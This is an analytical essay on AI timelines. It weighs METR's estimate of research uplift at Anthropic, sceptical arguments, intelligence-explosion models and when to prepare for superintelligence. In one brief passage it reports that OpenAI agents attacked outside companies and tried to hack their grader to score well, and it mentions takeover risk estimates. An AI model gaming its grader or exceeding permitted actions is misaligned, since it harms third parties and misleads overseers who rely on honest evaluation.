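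A defender of METR's estimate could also reply that if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the underlying cause. That is a fair point about the past, but it matters less for forecasts. A company that goes from using 20% of its compute for experiments to using 40% can double that share only once more, to 80%. If such shifts produced much of the acceleration, the present pace will be harder to sustain.

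#### Implausible reports of uplift

In his explainer, Tadepalli had shown that a sevenfold uplift would produce an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6. This seemed reasonable when Anthropic's staff were reporting twelve. He now thinks that even seven is implausible because of what it implies about trade-offs. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold uplift multiplies research effort by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. To lose as much by giving up experimental compute, a company would have to keep only

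(1 ÷ 2.9)^(1/0.45) ≈ 9%

of it. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. The compute answer implies an uplift of

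(1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.3,

and the staff answer implies about the same. With that uplift, overall progress would be only 10% to 12% faster.

The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025, rather than over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already doubled a researcher's speed, the total uplift would be about 2.7. The two companies may also differ. But Anthropic's acceleration began at about the time GPT-5.2 came out, so if its researchers had gained as little since then as OpenAI's, AI could not explain most of the change. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. Asking people what they would give up is also a better method than asking for a multiple, because they have to weigh the AI against something else they value.

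#### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli doubts that AI assistance decides which company is ahead. If better internal AI had become the main source of progress, the companies with the best models should be pulling away from the rest. Six months earlier, Tadepalli thought Google DeepMind was no longer competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest Gemini models have since largely closed the gap between publicly available models. Yet DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

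This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, and Google has enormous computing resources. Tadepalli also accepts that Google DeepMind may still be behind in its unreleased models. Google's recovery counts against the idea that a small lead in automated research quickly becomes permanent, but much less against the idea that AI is speeding up all three companies.

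### Whether the acceleration will sustain itself

METR's report could be right about the present without implying an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute after AI fully automates AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

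He breaks the feedback into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Recent experience considerably strengthens the case for the first link, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. In the growth model, this lowers the value of *r* needed for an explosion.

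The link from labour to effort is less certain. If progress had depended so heavily on compute that extra labour hardly mattered, AI labour could not have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. Davidson thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, some of which economists have endorsed. But it does not show what will happen with ten or a hundred times as much labour as now, when a shortage of experiments is more likely to limit progress. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, and better researchers alone could not discover those. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details are among the evidence that Anthropic removed.

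If Tadepalli is right that AI contributed little labour, Davidson's first link is weaker, but something else must have made progress faster. Part of the reason could be that research effort now yields more than it used to, as it did when developers began large-scale reinforcement learning. Davidson points out that this would strengthen the third link, from effort to capability. More compute for experiments, the explanation Tadepalli favours, would strengthen none of the links, because AI researchers cannot create compute by improving software.

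Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen, and he is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues are. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, so work that would have taken twenty years would take between seven and ten.

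## Obstacles between automated research and superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence to come late now accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow. As Tadepalli points out, METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. Its report is therefore no evidence against a long delay between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI, an AI that would match top experts in nearly every field.

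Forecasters who expect a short delay have modelled it only crudely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, calls the model's translation of research ability into general ability "very rough". The model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates a little later, which was one of his two main reasons for putting his median date for an automated coder about a year and a half after the model's.

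### From AI research to every other field

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives one of the fullest arguments for a long delay. Reed thinks that neither people nor machines get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have little for their models to practise on outside software. Programming is unusual because the internet holds millions of finished programs. For most other work it holds advice and commentary, but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess journalism instead of games. He thinks a more efficient learning method would not help much where the relevant data does not exist.

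Companies could try to simulate the missing practice, but they would need a way to tell whether a model was improving at the real task. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that no simulator can fully capture what customers want, because this is partly unknown until someone offers them something. Reed concludes that superintelligence will require years of putting AI to work throughout the economy.

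Slow feedback makes some skills hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose one negotiating style succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a learner that sees only wins and losses needs about 1,560 trials of each to tell them apart reliably. A computer can play that many games of chess very quickly, but nobody can negotiate the roughly 3,000 company mergers the comparison would require.

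AI companies buy training environments one field at a time, which is consistent with Reed's view. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that supplies them at $10 billion. To teach a model to handle cross-border company buyouts, for example, a supplier hires a practitioner to design realistic documents, spreadsheets and standards for success. Redwood Research adds that good judgement does not currently seem to transfer well between fields.

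But working field by field doesn't have to be slow. Reed cites a supplier's account that one engineer spends about a week on each environment. If 1,000 occupations needed 500 environments each, that would take 500,000 weeks of work, or 10,000 engineers for a year. At $5,000 a week, it would cost $2.5 billion, a quarter of what the industry is worth now. AI agents already help with the work. It is harder to write a reliable score for work whose results take years to appear.

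The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect a shortage of expert data to hold AI back, as he wrote when introducing the *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that learning methods are general even when the problems that inspired them are narrow. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful elsewhere. Automated researchers could therefore look for better methods using any test that is hard to fake, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

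Patel also paid for a study of what had improved pretraining between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better model designs, but the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more, which took no expertise in any other field. This is a good reply to Reed about pretraining, but a weaker one about the later training on professional tasks, for which companies still hire professionals.

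Reed's argument from Hayek is also weaker than it seems, because a lack of information that affects everyone does not stop a machine from being better than people. Human executives don't know what customers will want either, and they are the experts TED-AI has to match. The machine's disadvantage is that it lacks the practice experienced people have had.

A system could also fall short of TED-AI, and be poor at many jobs, but still be extremely powerful. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that people might have little chance of competing with an AI trained entirely inside a data centre. He gives a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

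A fair test of Reed's claim that AI needs practice in each field would be to train a model without data or graders from a field with slow, ambiguous results, such as running small businesses. If the model then ran real businesses better than experienced managers over a year, Reed would be wrong. If companies still have to buy new training environments for every profession after AI has taken over their research, he will look right.

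### Learning on the job and from few examples

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee who starts slowly may become indispensable within months, but a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed while customers use it. The model can keep notes and reread them, but reading notes about a skill is not the same as having it. A related weakness is data efficiency, since models need far more examples than people do to learn many things.

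In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought continual learning and data efficiency might be real barriers to current methods, though he was unimpressed by most other supposed barriers because AI had overcome one after another for a decade. He would not have been surprised if researchers had covered only a small part of the distance to human level.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the problem lies in the kind of model. He left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, that builds "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. In a December 2025 talk quoted in SNS's *How Learning Models Will Shape AI's Future* (2025), he said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models". In earlier talks he compared a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes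 send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun's conclusion is that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. But the figures also suggest that young children may not learn from little data after all. They learn from a different kind, which a company could collect.

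LeCun denies that larger language models will surpass people, but not that machines can. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes more bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. This year, generative models helped to settle mathematical problems that no person had solved, which has weakened the case against current methods but has done little to weaken LeCun's point about the physical world.

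Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a milder criticism in late 2025, when he told an interviewer that pretraining would run out of data and that the field was returning to an "age of research", in which new ideas would matter more than scale. If he is right, the date superintelligence arrives depends on how quickly someone has those ideas, and automated researchers might have them sooner than human researchers would.

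Kokotajlo thinks AI research may not require human-like learning. A company could pool the experience of thousands of working agents, update the model regularly, give it huge files of notes and build new training environments quickly. He argues that once AI had automated research this way, it would find better ways to learn. Reed answers that researchers inside a data centre could not tell which learning method was better without varied, realistic problems to test the methods on. Patel's unfamiliar video games are one source of such problems. They are cheap and plentiful, but unlike most jobs, they show the player a score.

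Reed also doubts that algorithms have become much more data-efficient, because better data seems to explain much of the recent progress. If Reed is right, Kokotajlo is counting on automated researchers to make a kind of advance that human researchers have seldom made. That would be a reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily a long one, because thousands of automated researchers could work on the problem at once.

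An employer could measure progress directly by giving an AI and a newly hired person the same job, the same introduction and the same corrections from a manager. If the AI improved as much as the person over six months, without its developer training it separately for that job, the obstacle would be gone. An AI that learned newly released games in as few hours as people need would be an earlier but weaker sign of progress.

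### Physical skill and slow experiments

A machine could be superintelligent without being able to fold a shirt, because the definition covers only cognitive tasks. Physical work still matters because some knowledge comes only from experiments, and AI would need some way to handle physical objects to build its own chips and power stations.

If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

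1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times as fast. With 40% of the time spent waiting, AI that works 100 times as fast as people speeds up the project only about 2.5-fold. Even infinitely fast AI would do no better than that. Running more experiments in parallel helps when they are independent, but not when each depends on the result of the last.

Better judgement could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many rounds, the same project would go nearly five times as fast. For superintelligence to transform medicine within a year or two, it would have to cut the waiting by much more than that, or simulations would have to replace most of the laboratory work.

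Training data for robots is scarce, because the internet contains a lot of text but few records of the forces and movements in manual work. In the interview summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra says AI systems could at first use human labour to build robots for themselves. She notes that robotics is improving quickly for the same reasons as language models, which are large models, plenty of data and learning by imitation. She thinks that within a year or two the AI systems could run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without people.

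The first part of her answer is convincing, since a superintelligent planner could direct human technicians by telephone, but the second is much more speculative. Even companies that have built many chip factories take several years to complete a new one, much of it spent on construction and on tuning hundreds of delicate steps.

Robots that fold laundry at human speed would be a modest sign of progress. A more convincing sign would be a robot that could repair the plumbing in a building it had not been trained on, about as fast as a plumber. Progress in experimental research would show in an AI-directed laboratory that repeatedly solved problems in a small fraction of the rounds of experiments that expert teams need.

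### Benchmarks and paid work

Sceptics have long pointed out that models pass law and medical exams without being able to do the job of a lawyer or a doctor. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tries to measure this gap using 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges compared its result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

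In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Agents handed in damaged files, left out parts of the job or produced amateurish work. Models were already doing very well on many academic tests, so the result was strong evidence that test scores exaggerated the models' usefulness.

Thirteen months later, the scores behind the sceptics' argument were much higher. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The odds of success had risen about 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold increase over the next thirteen months would bring the score to 95% by the end of 2027. But Anthropic's other leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. That is about a tenfold increase in the odds, and another tenfold increase would bring the score to only about 73%. Two dates are also too few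 to establish a trend, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest.

The rise is strong evidence against reading the 2.5% as a sign of some deep barrier, because developers removed much of what held agents back on these projects in about a year. It is weaker evidence against the view that learning over months is the real difficulty, because the index does not test that. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required conversation with the client, teamwork or a long wait to see whether the work had succeeded. Every project also starts from a complete brief, which many employees do not get.

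Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, and someone has to inspect each result to find the good ones. Patel complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. An editor has to remember what Patel disliked last month and guess what he will like in the next episode.

A score above 90% would show that AI had closed the gap for self-contained projects. Showing the same for jobs would require employers to leave AI in charge of whole positions for months, supervise it no more than they supervise people, and renew the arrangement because the results were good.

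### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical that an intelligence explosion will come soon. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Introducing the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. During the discussion, Erdil gave 10–20% for the next three years, a slightly lower estimate over a slightly longer period.

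Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that happens with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Such an explosion might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate research fully in 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He also expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear soon.

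Even some people who expect early dates share Erdil's doubt. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, with Lifland's inputs, improvements in research taste alone led to accelerating progress in only 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would have taken 20% longer than the one before. The group has since changed its dates in response to METR's report, but METR did not observe what happens after full automation.

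Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation with it, his two estimates imply an unusual timeline. The chance is about 10% a year until the end of 2028. To reach 50% by 2040, it then has to average only about 4% a year, since

0.8 × 0.96¹² ≈ 0.49.

On this reading, he thinks feedback from automated research will either work soon or prove too weak, in which case the obstacles will take many years to overcome.

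His forecast has also changed a lot. In April 2025 he appeared with Tamay Besiroglu in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. A median of 2040 is about 15 years earlier than that title implies, though "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean quite the same thing. Kokotajlo's record is better than most, since his 2021 scenario for AI through 2026 has held up surprisingly well, but he has also moved his dates both earlier and later.

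Some of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil will be testable within a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and AI research still depends on people at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo should move his dates later. If AI has replaced the researchers at a leading company by then, Erdil's date of 2040 will be hard to defend unless progress elsewhere has clearly failed to speed up.

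### Late capability and late effects

Unlike Erdil's median, which is about AI's capabilities, many other sceptical forecasts are about its effects. The best known is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, adopting those products and slowly reorganising work around them. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because hospitals, courts and factories adopt new tools only as fast as they can make them safe and change how people work.

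Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that by "normal" they do not mean trivial, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. According to the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued in a debate with Kokotajlo that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly. These claims could all be true even if a company built a superintelligent system in 2028.

But they also think that people, especially those with good tools, already do many important tasks nearly as well as possible, so AI has little room to surpass them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. This is the part of their view that bears on whether superintelligence is near, and anyone can check it. The autumn's proofs show that human mathematicians were far from the limit in their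 field, though politics may be less predictable than mathematics, however intelligent the forecaster.

If Reed is right, AI would need experience inside hospitals and businesses to surpass the experts there, so slow adoption would delay its progress. Otherwise, a system could become superintelligent inside a data centre before most businesses had adopted the previous year's model.

### What sceptics have to accept

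In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who leans toward scepticism, asks what responsible scepticism looks like. He divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the first and reject the others, as Reed does, or remain open to the first two and reject the third.

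In Williams's account, a responsible sceptic acknowledges how fast AI has improved. She does not dismiss current models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious mechanism that no machine could have. She can still start from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That principle counts most against the third claim, which predicts the fastest transformation in history. It counts less against the first, for which there is now direct evidence, though people dispute how much of the speed-up AI has caused.

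Williams knows of no sceptical argument that refutes the case for early superintelligence. At most, he thinks, the arguments show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less even and its effects more gradual than supporters expect. The obstacles above support that judgement. Each could add years to a forecast, but nobody has shown that any of them must, and agents closed much of one, the gap between test scores and paid projects, in thirteen months. Sceptics therefore have to admit that supporters might be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

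## When a possible event is close enough to act on

Whether a date is near depends on the lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare from start to finish. Five years, for example, is too little time to design and build most nuclear power stations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), imagines a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on stopping it, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

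### The chance of finishing too late

A preparation is late if the event comes first. If work begins in year *s* and has a lead time of *L* years, and the event arrives at an unknown time *T*, then

chance of being late = Pr(*T* < *s* + *L*).

Preparations that begin in 2026 and take 13 years would finish in 2039. The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 20% chance that AGI arrives by then, which would make the preparations late. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development. On their figures, the preparations would be at least that likely to be late, whether they took 13 years or only 13 months.

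Neither milestone is superintelligence, so people have somewhat longer to finish preparations that are needed only for superintelligence. But the panel's dates are for when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built.

The test can also be used in reverse, to find how long a preparation can take for a given risk of being late. If the panel's 20% is spread evenly, AGI has about a 1.7% chance of arriving each year, and the cumulative chance reaches 10% after about six years. Someone who will accept a 10% risk of being late can therefore choose a preparation that takes until early 2033 to finish. On the AI Futures Project's figures, even a one-year preparation is too slow for that person.

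An event can require action now even if it is unlikely to happen soon. At 1.7% a year, AGI has about an 8% chance of arriving within five years, but on the panel's figures, a 24-year preparation that starts today has a 40% chance of finishing after AGI arrives.

### Overpopulation on Mars

People argued about whether superintelligent AI was close enough to act on well before the current forecasts. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (2015), Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both problems might be hundreds of years away, and he didn't know how to work on them productively. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

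Russell thinks the comparison is false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to create more capable AI. He prefers to compare AI development to a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe. His version is a good answer to the suggestion that the problem may never arise, but a weaker one to Ng's complaint that useful work was impossible, because engineers know far more about breathing on Mars than anyone in 2015 knew about the design of a superintelligent machine.

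Ng's estimate of how far away human-level AI was looks much worse now. He thought it needed very different algorithms, partly because translation programs had been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. Machine translation has since become very good, although language models still learn from much more text than people do.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

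In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts to try to settle how seriously to take Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work. The survey quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied.

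| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He took this as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, yet he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. Bostrom's survey of highly cited researchers had included a question about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Only 29 people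 in that group replied, so this evidence is thin too, but it is more relevant to whether researchers see a threat.

Their main objection was that superintelligence being far off is no reason to ignore it. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and they argued that Etzioni's reasoning would also have justified ignoring climate change. The climate comparison is imperfect, since each year of emissions adds to later warming, while a year without AI safety research may do little harm if researchers can catch up. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not answer the main objection.

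The survey also asked for a single answer, not a probability. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years", but a 30% chance of something so consequential is not obviously too remote to act on.

Some of Bostrom's allies expected AI later than most researchers did. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued for starting work early because a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that means thirty years, work begun in 2014 would finish in 2044. Interpolating between the panel's dates gives about a 29% chance that this would be too late. Starting in 2026 instead would move the finish to 2056 and raise the chance by 19 percentage points, to 48%.

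### The case for waiting

That calculation assumes that a year of work in 2014 was worth as much as a year now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt this. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". If a year of early work is worth a fifth of a year of later work, a twelve-year head start saves only 2.4 years of later work, and the risk of being late falls from 48% to about 45%.

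But early work isn't always misdirected. In 2019, Russell worried about machines that pursue an objective without regard for anything their designers left out. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies while trying to score well on a test, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Some work is also useful only if it's done early. One commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a 2020 critique of Etzioni's later views, pointed out that learning which route to AGI is safest helps only if researchers find out before they commit to one.

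Attention is also limited, and in the 2020 article that prompted the critique, Etzioni called speculation about superintelligence a distraction from present problems such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in criminal sentencing. Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. These losses are real but easy to overlook because, unlike a disaster, a missing invention has no identifiable victims.

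False alarms also make the public less likely to heed later warnings. If officials act whenever a danger has a 20% chance of arriving within some period, and their estimates are accurate, nothing will happen after four out of five alarms. Each alarm may have been justified, but the public will remember the four failures and may ignore the fifth alarm. AI researchers already have this problem because of the confident predictions of the 1960s.

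### Whether there would be enough warning

Etzioni proposed waiting for warning signs, which he called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. These were AI that formulates its own learning problems, human-level self-driving cars, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He expected "ample time" to design safeguards after one of them appeared.

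Waiting is safe only if

warning time > time to agree that it is a warning + lead time.

Language models have been able to hold substantive conversations since about the end of 2022, so at least one of Etzioni's warning signs has appeared. It came more than 27 years before AGI if AGI arrives in 2050, the panel's median date, and about five years before TED-AI if that arrives in 2027. *Response to Oren Etzioni* also finds a tension in his proposal, since he chose signs that human-level AI was approaching, yet expected plenty of time after they appeared. It compares his advice to cutting money for disease control until an epidemic has begun.

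Better signs might help. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts to name important milestones and diagram how they depend on one another, so that governments know which to watch. But people also have to agree on what a sign means. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional exams and spread to consumers very quickly, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Agents in Redwood Research's trials have arguably done this on work that is easy to check, yet many experts still expect AGI decades from now.

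Governments also take a long time to act. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before starting will not have them ready when the layoffs come. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments start building expertise only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

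### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike an asteroid's path, the date of superintelligence may depend on what forecasters publish. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of a forecast affecting what it predicts. Gordon Moore noticed a steady rise in the number of components on a chip, and the industry then planned around it. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't follow the trend.

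Forecasts of early superintelligence could also prompt people to slow AI down, which would make the forecasts wrong. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

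Company leaders made similar calls. OpenAI's Sam Altman said development might have to be paced so that society could adapt its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits, though he still opposes a general pause.

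Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown, but their 2027 forecast assumes neither will happen. If governments take their advice and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast would otherwise have been right.

A forecast that tries to include the reaction to itself is harder to make. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. Now suppose that publishing a forecast raises the chance of a slowdown by half the number published. Publishing 55% raises it to 37.5%, and the true chance of arrival falls to about 41%. The forecast was accurate until people read it. The number that stays accurate is 44%, because publishing it raises the chance of a slowdown to 32%,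 and

0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 10% = 44%.

Nobody knows how strongly people react to real forecasts, or in which direction. A company that expects a rival to automate its research in 2027 may hurry instead, and the employees' statement describes intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Early dates can also attract investors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was leading the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forecasts are therefore most useful when there is a separate one for each policy under consideration.

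How much a slowdown helps also depends on the timeline. On the panel's figures, delaying AGI by two years lowers the chance that the 13-year preparation finishes too late only from 20% to about 17%. If AI would otherwise dominate top experts within 13 months, the same delay would nearly triple the time available.

### How much probability an action needs

An action is worth taking now if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let *C* be the cost, *B* the loss it would prevent if AI arrived too early for later action to work, and *p* the probability of such an early arrival. The action is worthwhile if *p* × *B* > *C*, or

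*p* > *C*/*B*.

The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how widely the required probability can vary.

| Action | Cost | Loss prevented if AI comes early | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff and equipment to test new models | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Strict safety rules for all leading developers | $50 billion | $250 billion | 20% |
| A slowdown of a year or two | $200 billion | $500 billion | 40% |

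The panel's figures imply roughly an 8% chance of AGI within five years, which would justify only the testing. Ege Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years would justify the testing and perhaps the rules. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% would justify the testing and the rules, and possibly the slowdown. People who disagree by decades about when superintelligence could arrive can therefore agree on the testing.

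The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If *B* is the survival of humanity, almost any probability seems high enough, and Etzioni compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. *Response to Oren Etzioni* answers that the chance of early AGI is not tiny, and is much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against. That is a fair answer for the probabilities in current forecasts. But an action can also make a catastrophe more likely. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If either acting or waiting could cause the same catastrophe, people have to judge which is more likely to cause it, because the size of the loss doesn't favor either choice.

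Measures that make sense on most timelines are cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if AGI comes late. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government capacity to test models before release, and better security against model theft. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which may be optimistic for small ones. Sarma and colleagues would add technical expertise inside government and ways to track what AI can do. They also think security measures should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

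Whether to impose strict rules or slowdowns depends more on when superintelligence could arrive, so governments can prepare the legal powers now and decide later whether to use them. Even preparing those powers may take too long. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines, so they suggest starting immediately with whatever governments and companies can do fastest.
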